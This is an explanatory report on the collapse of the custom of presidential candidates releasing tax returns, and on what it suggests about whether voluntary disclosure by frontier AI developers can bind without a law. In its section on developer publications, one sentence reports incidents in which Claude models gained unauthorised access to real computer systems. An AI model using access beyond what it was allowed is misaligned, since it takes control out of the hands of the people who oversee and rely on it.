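# The broken custom of releasing presidential tax returns, and whether voluntary disclosure can bind AI developers without a law

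## The two disclosure customs and what it means for a norm to bind

A disclosure norm is a shared expectation that certain people or organisations will publish certain information. Those who don't publish risk criticism and lost trust, but no legal penalty. A mandate is a legal duty to publish, with a penalty for failing to. Norms are faster to set up and easier to adjust than laws, which makes them attractive where a technology changes quickly. The American custom of releasing presidential tax returns offers some evidence on whether a norm can hold once publishing becomes expensive or embarrassing.

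By custom, candidates for president publish their income tax returns, although no law requires them to. Every president, vice president and major-party nominee from 1974 to 2012 disclosed substantial tax information, usually a complete return, as the tax historian Joseph Thorndike told Congress in *Voluntary Tax Return Disclosure by U.S. Presidents* (2019). Donald Trump released none in 2016 and won the election. Legal scholars class customs like this one as constitutional norms, which Gould's *Codifying Constitutional Norms* (2021) defines as the nonlegal principles that govern officials' conduct, the workings of government, and campaigns and elections.

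Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have a similar but younger custom. Since 2023 they have promised governments to report publicly what their models can do and how they test them for danger. Some places now require parts of this reporting by law, including California under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). How much should stay voluntary is still unsettled. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) that a legal requirement would stop developers from withdrawing their disclosures as models become more powerful. In 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support".

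### What a tax return shows

A federal income tax return consists of a main form, the 1040, and any schedules and attachments the taxpayer's finances require. The 1040 lists income by source (wages, dividends, rent, retirement benefits) and then deductions (Fortune, 2016). A reader can use it to work out what share of income the person paid in tax. Much of the interesting detail is in the schedules. Thorndike points out that without them, a reader cannot see things like business income and expenses.

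The U.S. Code's *Verification of returns* (2011) requires taxpayers to include a declaration under penalty of perjury with the returns they send to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS can audit any return, and its manual requires an audit of every sitting president's returns, but it is not allowed to publish them. *Disclosure of Federal Tax Return Information to Congressional Committees* (Chung, 2025) explains that section 6103 of the tax code keeps returns confidential unless the taxpayer consents or a statute makes an exception, and that officials who break the rule face criminal punishment and civil liability. The section has no special provision for presidents or candidates. Unless a congressional committee uses its power to request a candidate's return, voters can lawfully see it only if the candidate releases it.

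Candidates do have to file one disclosure, a public financial report called Form 278e. It is due within 30 days of becoming a candidate or by May 15 of that year, whichever is later, and at least 30 days before the election. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) sets the rules, and the form's nine parts cover outside positions, assets, income, debts, gifts and other matters. Candidates file the report with the Federal Election Commission, then OGE staff review it and certify it once it complies with the law, according to OGE's *Public Financial Disclosure* page. A candidate who files more than 30 days late owes $200. According to *What Should Presidential Candidates Tell Us About Themselves?* (Dharia, Lavine and colleagues, 2020), the fine for not filing at all can reach $50,000, and knowingly falsifying the report can bring up to a year in prison.

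This compulsory report reveals less than a voluntarily released tax return on most of the points that campaigns have fought over. Candidates give the value of assets in broad ranges, the highest of which is "greater than $50 million". Dharia and colleagues note that candidates need not list their businesses' debts or name their business partners. Horwitz (2016), in *What's Under the Hood*, a one-page brief from the think tank Third Way, adds that the report leaves out the candidate's tax payments, deductions and charitable gifts. No one audits the report for accuracy as the IRS audits a return. It does list assets and debts, which a tax return mostly does not, so neither document replaces the other. More generally, a mandate secures only the information that its drafters thought to ask for, and Congress created this one in 1978.

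### What AI developers publish

The basic document is the system card (some developers say "model card"), which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its capabilities, risks and safety tests. A safety framework is a standing document in which a developer says which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model shows them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with a published framework. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Developers also publish incident reports. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

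The developer writes all of these documents itself, and checking is patchy. Developers sometimes plan outside reviews, as Anthropic did with METR after those incidents, but the developer usually decides whether to invite reviewers and what they may see. Even reports on whether a company has kept its promises tend to come from the company. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI assessed its own progress in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025).

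Anthropic says safety frameworks are meant for researchers, governments and the public. Few members of the public are likely to read a long technical report, so specialists do much of the reading for them. Researchers at Stanford's CRFM, for example, read OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini to produce the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which scores the company's openness point by point.

Presidential candidates file their tax returns with the IRS under threat of prosecution, and only releasing them to the public is voluntary. A released return therefore carries some assurance that it is true. A system card depends much more on trust in the developer, who chooses which tests to run, how to describe the results and whether to publish them. In 2025, Anthropic proposed narrowing this gap by making it illegal for a developer to lie about complying with its own framework.

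### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Candidates never signed anything. AI developers did, and that gives outsiders a text to hold them to. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September and Apple in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. The full text, which OpenAI reprinted in *Moving AI governance forward*, has eight commitments:

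1. Have staff and outside experts probe models for dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft and insider threats.
4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for instance by paying rewards.
5. Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images.
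6. Report publicly on models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

The sixth commitment is the disclosure norm itself. Companies agreed to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. Each report should cover the company's safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may withhold details of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

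The words "within scope" limit which models the commitments cover. In the July version, commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which includes GPT-4 and Claude 2. If the frontier moves as new models come out, a company that trails the leader could keep releasing models without ever having to report on them. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead requires that a model be more powerful than the same company's most advanced one. That brings in companies behind the frontier but still excludes a company's smaller models.

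In both versions, the companies intend their promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force, so the parties saw the norm as a temporary step before a mandate. Neither version names anyone to check on progress. An Associated Press story published by PBS on the day of the announcement, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), pointed out that the commitments gave no detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

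The second set of promises dates from May 2024, when the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen organisations signed, including xAI, France's Mistral AI, G42 of Abu Dhabi and China's Zhipu.ai. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai followed in February 2025. The signatories reaffirmed the White House list, including public reporting, and each also promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France.

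AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is fairly specific about what a framework should contain. A developer sets thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It explains how it chose them, how it will keep risks below them and what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Developers also promise to be open with the public about how they do this, except where publishing would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks, so a developer can answer that they don't. Developers may change their approach later if they tell the public and give their reasons.

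### When a norm binds

A norm binds an actor if the actor complies when doing so is against its interests. Promises like these are easy to keep otherwise, so a useful test looks at the hard cases. A candidate who releases a tax return makes what Thorndike calls "a real sacrifice of personal and financial privacy", and risks far more if the return contains something that could lose votes. A developer that writes a thorough system card spends staff time, and may have to delay a launch while a rival ships or publish a test result that frightens customers or regulators.

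On this definition, a long record of compliance can be weaker evidence than it looks. Candidates with dull tax returns and developers with good test results would probably publish anyway, so their compliance does not show that the norm binds. Wang and colleagues see the same difficulty in the White House commitments and recommend that companies report whether they changed anything as a result of signing. Outsiders also often cannot see what someone would lose by disclosing, because any embarrassing fact is in the unreleased document. The most informative cases are those in which the loss is visible from outside, such as a race between two launches, or in which the document later becomes public some other way.

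Binding is also a matter of degree. A norm may bind one candidate and not another, or bind a developer only until complying becomes too burdensome. Mandates can fail to bind too, since a rich candidate with something to hide might rather pay a $50,000 fine than disclose.

An actor can fall short of a norm in four ways. The plainest is flouting, which means openly refusing to comply. For example, a candidate releases no tax returns, or a developer launches a frontier model without a system card.

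Delayed disclosure is harder to judge. As vice president, George H. W. Bush released no returns for three years, saying the terms of his blind trust prevented it, and then published them during his 1984 reelection campaign. Similarly, when a system card appears a month after its model, the information comes out, but people have already been using the model without it.

Partial disclosure can look very much like compliance. Several candidates in the 2016 Republican primaries published their Forms 1040 without the schedules. Thorndike shows that if Richard Nixon had released only that form in 1973, nobody could have found his improper deduction for donating his vice-presidential papers. A developer could likewise publish a long system card that leaves out the tests for dangerous capabilities. Readers can spot the gap only if they already know what a complete document would contain.

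The last way is to rewrite the promise. A developer can edit its safety framework so that conduct which would have breached the old version complies with the new one. The Seoul commitments allow developers to make changes if they explain them publicly, so the clearest breach is a silent revision, meaning a material change to a published commitment that the developer leaves out of its own account of the revision. The tax custom has no text to edit, but candidates can reinterpret it. No standard sets how many years of returns are enough, so a nominee who releases two can claim to have honoured the custom as fully as one who releases thirty. In *How Constitutional Norms Break Down*, Chafetz and Pozen use the term decomposition for weakening a norm by reinterpreting it while claiming to comply, and argue that under some conditions this is more worrying than open flouting.

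### The evidence and its limits

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether disclosure norms bind. The tax-return custom supplies decades of real decisions by people with much to lose, but it is only one custom in one country. Bills and court rulings on candidates' returns show what lawmakers tried and what judges allowed, but offer little evidence of how candidates would have behaved under a law that survived. Theory can explain why an audience might punish silence, given assumptions that real audiences may not meet. Experiments and polls test those assumptions, usually on people with little at stake. Studies of other industries follow firms with real money at stake, though the risks of an AI model may be harder to measure than what those firms disclose.

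Evidence about AI developers is more direct, but it is recent and mostly comes from what they choose to publish. Scorecards count public documents, and Wang and colleagues caution that a company that scores zero may have kept its promise without publishing proof. Comparing successive versions of a safety framework shows what a developer changed, but seldom why. Incident reports cover only the incidents a developer noticed and chose to disclose. The first disclosure laws should eventually let researchers compare developers' behaviour with and without a mandate, but SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and developers had already begun publishing much of this material.

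## The tax-return custom from 1973 to 2024 and how it broke

### Nixon, Ford and Carter

A few candidates released tax returns before anyone expected them to. In 1952 Richard Nixon, then running for vice president, faced questions about his personal finances. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic presidential nominee, released ten years of returns, his running mate did much the same, and they challenged the Republicans to match them. Nixon declined, but Dwight Eisenhower, the Republican presidential nominee, felt he had to publish a summary. Thorndike, who described the episode in a 2021 article, writes that years passed before another major candidate followed. In 1968 George Romney let reporters examine 12 years of returns while seeking the Republican nomination. Nixon won the nomination and released no returns in that campaign or the next, according to PolitiFact.

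The custom dates from 1973, when Nixon was president. A lawsuit mentioned a tax deduction he had taken for giving his vice-presidential papers to the National Archives, and a newspaper reporter noticed. Congress had removed nearly all the tax benefit of such gifts in 1969. The deed for the papers carried a date from before the change, but nobody signed it until April 1970, nine months too late, according to History News Network's *Why We Ask to See Candidates' Tax Returns*. Someone inside the IRS then leaked details of Nixon's recent returns. Journalists reported that he had paid $793 in federal income tax for 1970 and $878 for 1971, on an income of about $262,000 each year, according to *Presidential Tax Transparency* (Blank, 2021).

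Nixon said "I am not a crook" at the end of a detailed discussion of his finances in November 1973, though most people now associate the remark with Watergate. Three weeks later he released four years of returns and invited a congressional committee to examine them. The committee found that he owed $476,431 in back taxes and interest, roughly half his net worth. The IRS had already audited two of those years and accepted the returns as filed, and one of its officials had complimented Nixon on how carefully they were prepared.

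Nixon gave in and released his tax returns only after a leak had made much of the story public, and the release did not save him from the scandal. Thorndike still traces the whole custom to that release, since later politicians published their returns because Nixon had.

The next president, Gerald Ford, released no returns, but when he ran for election in 1976 he gave out ten years of summary data, including his income and the tax he had paid. Jimmy Carter, his opponent, released one complete return as a candidate and another as president in 1977. After that, every president through Barack Obama released a complete return in each year in office, usually around the April filing deadline. Vice presidents did nearly the same. But presidents have typically not released the return for their last year in office, which they file after leaving.

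### How many returns, how complete and how early

Nominees were much less consistent than presidents. The table below gives Thorndike's estimates of how many returns the public could see for each major-party nominee. He calls the figures provisional. They rest partly on old news coverage, and some differ from the Congressional Research Service's counts. For some nominees, they include returns released in earlier campaigns or in public office.

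| Election | Democratic nominee | Returns | Republican nominee | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Jimmy Carter | 1 | Gerald Ford | 0 (summary data) |
| 1980 | Jimmy Carter | 5 | Ronald Reagan | 1 |
| 1984 | Walter Mondale | 11 | Ronald Reagan | 5 |
| 1988 | Michael Dukakis | 5 | George H. W. Bush | 14 |
| 1992 | Bill Clinton | 12 | George H. W. Bush | 18 |
| 1996 | Bill Clinton | 19 | Robert Dole | 30 |
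| 2000 | Al Gore | 8 | George W. Bush | 9 |
| 2004 | John Kerry | 20 | George W. Bush | 13 |
| 2008 | Barack Obama | 7 | John McCain | 2 |
| 2012 | Barack Obama | 11 | Mitt Romney | 2 |
| 2016 | Hillary Clinton | 24 | Donald Trump | 0 |

The number of years of returns that nominees released never settled at a standard. Some of the variation reflects the length of a career in public life more than openness. Of Hillary Clinton's 24 years of returns, she released eight for the 2016 race, and the rest came from her earlier campaigns and her husband's presidency. Republican nominees seem to have disclosed less over time, from Dole's 30 years of returns to two each for McCain and Romney, but with so few nominees this could easily be chance.

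The timing of releases also varied. Reagan released his single return in August 1980, after winning the nomination. Both nominees released theirs before their conventions in 1988 and in mid-April in 1992, and mid-April then became the usual time, according to *Here's Why Delaying His Taxes Could Be Disastrous for Trump* (Tully, 2016). Some politicians moved much earlier, such as Elizabeth Warren, who released ten years of returns in August 2018, months before she announced that she was running.

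Candidates also disagreed about what a release should contain. George W. Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, several times left out forms and statements, then gave fuller versions to certain news organisations that asked. Some spouses who filed separately also made only partial releases. Geraldine Ferraro, the Democratic nominee for vice president in 1984, faced complaints until her husband released his personal returns, but he still withheld those of his partnerships and his property business. In 2004 John Kerry's wife eventually released her Form 1040 for one year, but not the rest of the return.

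Nobody had the authority to settle what the custom required. Thorndike lists basic questions it left open, such as whether primary candidates should take part and whether showing papers to a few chosen reporters counts as a release. This vagueness probably helped the custom last unbroken from 1980 to 2012, because a reluctant candidate could comply by publishing a single return.

### Reluctant candidates before 2016

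Several candidates put off releasing their returns. Reagan resisted thorough disclosure in 1976 and again in 1980, though as president he continued Carter's practice of releasing his returns every year. George H. W. Bush withheld his returns as vice president, citing his blind trust, but when he ran for reelection in 1984, he amended the trust's terms and released them.

Mitt Romney, whose father had opened 12 years of returns to reporters in 1968, posed the hardest test of the custom before 2016. In January 2012 he published his 2010 return and an estimate for 2011, but he put off releasing the actual 2011 return until late September, a few weeks after his nomination. Meanwhile, Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, wrongly accused him of having paid no taxes for years. The 2011 return showed that Romney had paid 14% of his gross income in tax, and Democrats attacked him for the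 low rate and for his private equity investments.

Romney's case is some of the best evidence that the norm could bind a nominee. He plainly did not want to publish and had reason to expect attacks if he did, but he published anyway. Journalists and opponents enforced the norm by complaining for months. Tully thinks the delay did the damage, by giving Reid an opportunity to attack and drawing more attention to the return when it came out. But the effect of the delay is hard to separate from that of the 14% rate. A later candidate with a low tax rate might have concluded that Romney should have released earlier, or that he should never have released at all.

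One prominent candidate, Ross Perot, had already refused. A billionaire who ran as an independent in 1992 and won 18.9% of the vote, he never released a return, according to Tully. Accounts of the custom usually leave him out. Roll Call's *Presidential Candidates' Tax Returns*, from October 2016, describes Trump as the only presidential candidate since Nixon to have released no tax information, which is true only among major-party nominees. Perot and a number of primary candidates also released nothing. The custom seems to have been strongest among people who had spent years in public office, and Perot, like Trump, came to politics from business.

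### Why a partial release can hide what matters

In the 2016 primaries, several candidates followed the custom but disclosed little. Marco Rubio, Ted Cruz and John Kasich each covered between four and seven years, but released almost nothing except the Form 1040. Among the Democrats, Bernie Sanders at first released only the two pages of his 2014 form and published the complete return much later. Two other Republicans released complete returns. Jeb Bush released 33, a record, and Carly Fiorina released two.

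Partial releases were easily mistaken for full ones. In March 2016 Tully wrote that every candidate except Trump had followed the custom, and named Cruz and Kasich among those who had provided their returns. Cruz's and Kasich's releases were missing schedules. Most voters probably overlooked this too, since a business journalist writing about tax disclosure did.

From Nixon's Form 1040 alone, readers in 1973 could have seen a large income and a tiny tax bill. They might well have been suspicious, but they could not have seen that the cause was a gift of papers he valued at $576,000, or how he treated the profits from selling his New York apartment and part of his estate in San Clemente, California. According to Thorndike, these items made up most of what he owed.

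The number of years released also matters. Nixon first claimed the deduction on his 1969 return and carried the unused part over to later years. If he had released only his latest return, readers would have needed the unreleased 1969 return to trace the deduction to its origin.

Blank argues that even complete returns give a one-sided view, because a return records what the taxpayer believes he owes. It may not show whether the IRS disagreed, imposed a penalty or reached a settlement. Wealthy candidates can also keep a lot of information off their personal returns by holding assets through businesses. In Nixon's case, the IRS missed what he owed, and a congressional committee with the power to investigate later established it.

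Thorndike raised a more basic problem in 2021. A candidate swears to the return he files with the IRS, but nobody swears that the copy given to reporters matches it. The IRS may not comment on anyone's taxes, so it could not point out a missing page or an altered figure. Voters have to trust the candidate, much as readers of a system card have to trust the developer.

### How Trump refused

Trump at first supported the custom. In 2012 he pressed Romney to release his returns, and said that people who could not see a candidate's returns would suspect something was wrong. In May 2014 he promised to release his own if he ran for office, and in February 2015 he said he had no objection to doing so. In January 2016, by then a candidate, he called his returns "very beautiful" on television and said the public would be satisfied at the appropriate time.

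In February 2016 Trump gave a new reason for waiting, saying that the IRS was auditing several years of his returns and that he would release nothing until it had finished. At a debate that month he promised a decision "over the next couple of months". In May he said he would not release the returns before the election, and he told an interviewer who asked about his tax rate that it was "none of your business". Sam Nunberg, a former adviser, has said that by November 2014 he had persuaded Trump to withhold the returns. If Nunberg's account is true, the later promises were never serious.

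Taxpayers can publish their returns during an audit, because the confidentiality law binds officials and not the taxpayer. The IRS confirmed this in February 2016, and Nixon had released his returns while the IRS was examining them. Trump's explanation that he was under audit also did not cover every year, because the IRS had already closed its audit of his returns for 2002 to 2008. A cautious lawyer might still advise a client to wait, since outside experts could find problems that the auditors had missed. Almost any candidate with complicated finances could give that reason for secrecy.

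The audit explanation was politically useful because Trump never had to say that voters had no right to see his returns. He could accept the custom in principle and postpone complying, with no deadline after which anyone could say he had broken it. George H. W. Bush's blind trust had served a similar purpose, but Bush eventually released his returns.

The people who had enforced the custom in 2012 were slower to act in early 2016. Tully noted that nobody asked Trump about his returns at either of the early March debates, but expected both critics and supporters to press him hard later. He warned that delay could be disastrous for the campaign. Reince Priebus, who chaired the Republican National Committee, called Romney's stalling "not good" but told an interviewer in May that he did not know whether Americans cared about Trump's returns. The issue came up later, including in a debate where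 Hillary Clinton suggested that Trump might have paid no federal income tax for years. Trump won the election without releasing his returns.

Some of Trump's returns became public later, so outsiders can now judge what he stood to lose by releasing them. In September 2020 the *New York Times* reported, from records it had obtained, that he had paid no federal income tax in 11 of the 18 years it examined, and $750 in each of 2016 and 2017. He was also in a long dispute with the IRS over a deduction that had helped him get a $72.9 million refund. A candidate campaigning on his success in business had strong reasons to keep that private. The 2016 election was therefore a hard test of whether the norm was binding, and Trump did not follow it.

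### Practice since 2016

Trump continued to refuse in office, and in 2017 he became the first president since Ford not to release a return while serving. That April, thousands of people marched in protest in more than 150 places around the country. In May he said that he might publish his returns after leaving the presidency. By November 2018 he was calling them "extremely complex". Congressional committees and prosecutors tried to obtain them by legal means, and a House committee published six years of returns in December 2022.

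Joe Biden returned to the old practice. He released his 2019 return hours before his first debate with Trump in September 2020, bringing his total to 22 years of returns, NHPR reported. Tax Notes' *Presidential Tax Returns* page held 26 Biden returns by late 2024, which is consistent with one new release each year since. In 2024 he released his return on the day of the filing deadline, reporting an income of $619,976 and a federal tax rate of 23.7%, according to Marshall Independent's *Tax Day reveals split in how Biden, Trump would govern* (2024).

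When Kamala Harris replaced Biden as the Democratic nominee in 2024, 20 years of her tax returns were already public. Trump again released none. His campaign did not answer a request for them that July, according to Tax Notes' *No Sign of Trump Releasing Tax Returns* (2024).

Trump's refusal to release his tax returns did not spread to the running mates in 2016, when Mike Pence and his Democratic counterpart, Tim Kaine, each released ten years of returns. In 2020 Harris, then running for vice president, brought her total to 15 years. But JD Vance had released nothing by mid-October 2024, which is the clearest sign so far that withholding may outlast Trump. His opponent, Tim Walz, had already published more than ten years of returns as a congressman and governor, according to the Walz Flanagan campaign's *Walz called on other candidates running for governor*.

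Trump has continued to resist disclosure in his second term. In August 2026 he asked a court to block an order to hand over tax returns and other records to the BBC, according to Raw Story's *Trump tries to block the release of his financial records* (2026). A settlement with the Justice Department shields him from audits of past returns, according to Lee's *Todd Blanche Kept Trump's Tax Audit Shield* (2026), so his old explanation that he was under audit would be harder to use now.

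Trump has meanwhile kept filing the financial report that the law requires, while ignoring the custom of releasing tax returns. His 2026 filing showed that he took in nearly $1.2 billion from his cryptocurrency businesses the year before, according to Associated Press' *Federal filing shows Trump took in about $1.2 billion from crypto businesses* (2026). The legal requirement has produced information that could well embarrass him, although it still does not tell voters what he paid in tax.

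### Whether the norm died or survives in one party

Thorndike wondered in 2021 whether the custom was still alive. It has arguably died, because the two parties no longer share the expectation behind it. Republican voters and leaders nominated Trump three times without insisting on his returns. Democrats may keep publishing theirs as a campaign tactic to set themselves apart from him, and they could drop it against a different opponent.

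The other reading is that the norm survives among Democrats. Biden resumed the annual releases, although he could have cited Trump's example for not doing so. Zaretsky reports in *Harris* that Thorndike took Harris's 20 years of returns as a sign of her party's commitment to transparency. The habit also seems to be reaching the next group of candidates. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, is considering a run for president in 2028. In July 2026 he let reporters review more than 700 pages of tax filings covering four years, according to Austin (2026), in *Tax returns show California's Newsom earning between $1.7 million and $2 million*.

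Biden and Harris were weak tests of the norm. Biden's finances were ordinary for a senior politician, and Thorndike thought Harris's returns reflected "a cautious regard for public perceptions". Newsom is a stronger test, because he owns wineries and restaurants through a blind trust and the Justice Department had recently opened investigations into him and his wife. But he had released nothing since 2022, and his returns do not identify the individual businesses, so nobody can tell which of them made money.

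It is also too early to call this a difference between the parties, because Trump has been the only Republican nominee since 2012. His rivals in 2016 all released something, and so did Pence. A third possibility is that Republicans made an exception for Trump. The 2028 primaries should help settle this, particularly if Vance runs. In October 2026, Trump would not say whether he would endorse Vance (Datoc, 2026, *Trump says he hasn't spoken to Vance about a 2028 endorsement*). The one-party reading would look much stronger if another Republican nominee also withheld his returns, whereas publication would mean the norm had survived in both parties, with Trump as the exception.

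On the evidence so far, Democrats still follow the norm, but it has lost much of its use. It yields returns only from candidates willing to release them, and voters had the most to learn from the returns of the candidate who refused.

### What one case can show

Presidential nominees released their tax returns for decades, through close elections and some embarrassment, until one refused and still became president. This one case shows that a long record of compliance doesn't guarantee that someone with more to lose will comply. AI developers have a much shorter record, so it should reassure people even less.

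This case cannot show how often disclosure norms fail, because people study it for having failed and pay less attention to customs that hold. Presidential elections also differ from the market for AI models. American voters choose between two main candidates on one day, and many will not abandon their party over a missing document. A company buying AI models has several developers to choose from and can switch next month. Developers that don't disclose might therefore be more likely to lose customers than candidates are to lose votes, but this might not hold if buyers care mostly about price and performance.

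Trump lost the national popular vote in 2016 and won through narrow margins in a few states, so his victory does not show that withholding his returns did him no harm. It could have lost him many votes without changing the outcome. He also withheld his returns in 2020 and lost, and few people would take that as proof that secrecy lost him the presidency. His decision depended on whether publishing would have hurt him more, and given what the *Times* later found, he may well have judged that it would.

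Future candidates will not have a careful estimate of the political damage either. They will know that Romney published under pressure and lost, and that Trump refused and won. A candidate with something to hide may find that comparison persuasive, even though it proves very little.

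## Attempts to make candidates' tax returns public by law

After 2016, several lawmakers concluded that the custom should be made law. California tried to use its control of the ballot to require disclosure, a House committee used an old power to request returns from the IRS, and Congress debated new laws. Ten years after Trump's first refusal, no law requires a presidential candidate to publish a tax return.

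### California's ballot requirement

California's legislature first passed a bill in 2017 that would have kept presidential candidates off the primary ballot unless they released their returns. Governor Jerry Brown, a Democrat like most of the legislators behind the bill, vetoed it. He asked whether states would next demand health records or high school report cards, and whether the demands would depend on which party was in power. His worry was realistic, because Arizona's legislature had passed a bill in 2011 requiring presidential candidates to submit a birth certificate. Arizona's governor vetoed that bill, but 14 other states had considered something similar.

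In July 2019 the legislature tried again with Senate Bill 27 (SB 27), and a new governor, Gavin Newsom, signed it. The law specified most of what the custom had left vague. As California's chief justice, Cantil-Sakauye (2019), explained in *Patterson v. Padilla*, a candidate had to give California's secretary of state copies of every federal income tax return from the five most recent tax years at least 98 days before the primary. The secretary would post them online within five days, after removing details such as home addresses and medical information.

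But the law covered only primaries, so an independent like Ross Perot could have ignored it. A president sure of renomination could also have skipped California's primary and still appeared on the state's ballot in November.

On October 2, 2019, a federal district court temporarily blocked the law, finding that its challengers would probably win on four grounds. The central one was the qualifications clause of the US Constitution, which requires a president to be a natural-born citizen, at least 35 years old and resident in the country for 14 years. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1995 that states may not add to the similar list for members of Congress. California could answer that filing copies is a formality open to anyone, like collecting signatures, but states normally justify such formalities as a way to keep elections orderly, whereas SB 27 made candidates disclose their private finances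 to get on the ballot. The court also thought the law probably violated the First Amendment and the guarantee of equal protection, and conflicted with the Ethics in Government Act of 1978, in which Congress had already decided what candidates must disclose.

California's Supreme Court struck down the requirement on November 21, five days before the filing deadline. All seven justices agreed that it violated article II, section 5(c) of the state constitution, which provides for an open presidential primary that includes everyone the secretary of state finds to be a "recognized" candidate nationally or in California. Candidates can leave the ballot only by swearing that they are not running. Voters had added the clause in 1972 to guarantee themselves a full choice. The legislature's analysts had studied the federal Constitution at length but missed this clause, even though in 2017 they had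 dealt with a conflict with the clause next to it, which covers general elections.

Cantil-Sakauye accepted that tax returns might give voters important information, but held that under the state constitution voters must decide whether a refusal to release them "will have consequences at the ballot box". This left enforcement to voters, who had already elected Trump without seeing his returns. Because the decision rests on California's constitution, it does not settle what Congress or another state could require. It also left in place SB 27's matching rule for candidates for governor, an office over which California has much more control.

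### The House request under section 6103

Congress already had a way to get the returns. Section 6103 of the tax code keeps returns confidential, but it also provides that the Treasury "shall furnish" any return that the chair of the House Ways and Means Committee requests in writing. The power dates from 1924, and one Senate committee and one joint committee also have it. After Democrats won the House in 2018, the new Ways and Means chair, Richard Neal, requested six years of returns for Trump and several of his businesses, along with the IRS's audit files. Neal said the committee wanted to find out how well the IRS audits presidents.

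| Date | Event | Days since the request |
|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2019 | Neal sends the request | 0 |
| May 6, 2019 | The Treasury refuses | 33 |
| July 2, 2019 | The committee sues | 90 |
| July 30, 2021 | The Justice Department, now under Biden, says the Treasury must comply | 849 |
| December 14, 2021 | A district court rules against Trump | 986 |
| August 9, 2022 | A federal appeals court agrees | 1,224 |
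| November 22, 2022 | The Supreme Court declines to intervene | 1,329 |
| November 30, 2022 | The committee receives the returns | 1,337 |
| December 30, 2022 | The committee publishes them | 1,367 |

The committee waited three years and almost eight months for documents that the statute required the Treasury to hand over. Trump's Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, argued that the request served no legitimate legislative purpose and that Democrats really wanted to expose the president. The courts rejected this kind of argument only after Trump had lost the 2020 election and left office, so the returns came too late to inform voters that year.

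Luck also played a part. The Justice Department changed its position only because a Democrat won the presidency, and Republicans were due to take control of the House 34 days after the returns arrived. If the court had moved somewhat more slowly or the House majority had changed earlier, the effort would probably have ended. A future president could reasonably expect to outlast a similar request.

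### What the committee learned about presidential audits

The committee found that the IRS's compulsory presidential audit programme, which dates from 1977, had barely operated under Trump. The IRS opened only one such audit during his presidency, of his 2016 return, on April 3, 2019, the day Neal sent his letter. It did not finish that audit before he left office. According to an internal IRS memo, the agency lacked the staff to examine every issue on a return that drew on more than 400 pass-through businesses, which report their profits on their owners' tax returns.

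Neal's stated purpose therefore concerned a real failure, whatever other motives Democrats had. Even a full release of Trump's returns would not have revealed that failure. Outsiders had assumed for years that the IRS was conducting the audits. Only an internal rule of the IRS, which answers to the president, required them, and confidentiality law barred the agency from telling anyone that it had fallen behind.

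The dispute over auditing Trump escalated in January 2026, when Trump, two of his sons and the Trump Organization sued the IRS and the Treasury for $10 billion because an IRS contractor had leaked his tax information to the press. As president, Trump controlled the agencies he was suing. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Trump v. Internal Revenue Service* (2026), the Justice Department had argued in other taxpayers' suits over the same contractor's leaks that claims were too late, that the damages were wrong and that the government was not liable for a contractor, but it filed no defence against Trump. The judge, Kathleen Williams, asked both sides whether they had a real dispute, but the plaintiffs dropped the case three days before the answers were due. The Justice Department then announced a settlement.

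The next day Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general and Trump's former personal lawyer, signed an order releasing Trump, his relatives and his companies from government claims, including any over tax returns they had already filed. The order could be worth more than $100 million to Trump, according to *Judge Blasts Trump's 'Improper' $10 Billion Lawsuit Against IRS* (Rainey, 2026).

In July Williams ruled that Trump had brought the suit for an improper purpose and that the two sides had never been opponents. She also wrote that the protection from audits "directly contravenes" a statute that forbids a president to ask the IRS to end an audit. Two Democratic senators quoted that passage when they asked the IRS whether it was carrying out the order (Warren and Wyden, 2026). The statute exempts the attorney general, which gives Blanche's defenders an argument, but Trump stood to benefit and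 his lawyers had negotiated the deal.

Williams nevertheless did not void the protection, according to *Judge said Trump's $10 billion leaked IRS tax return lawsuit was filed* (Tucker and Durkin Richer, 2026). Rainey explains that she had no jurisdiction over it because nobody had filed it in her court. She instead barred Trump and the government from presenting it as a legal settlement in official proceedings.

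Two Republican senators then won a concession by withholding their votes to confirm Blanche as attorney general. The Justice Department confirmed in writing that the protection covers only the people and company that sued, and only past claims, according to *'There is no Fund'* (Jalonick and Durkin Richer, 2026). The IRS can still audit returns Trump files from now on.

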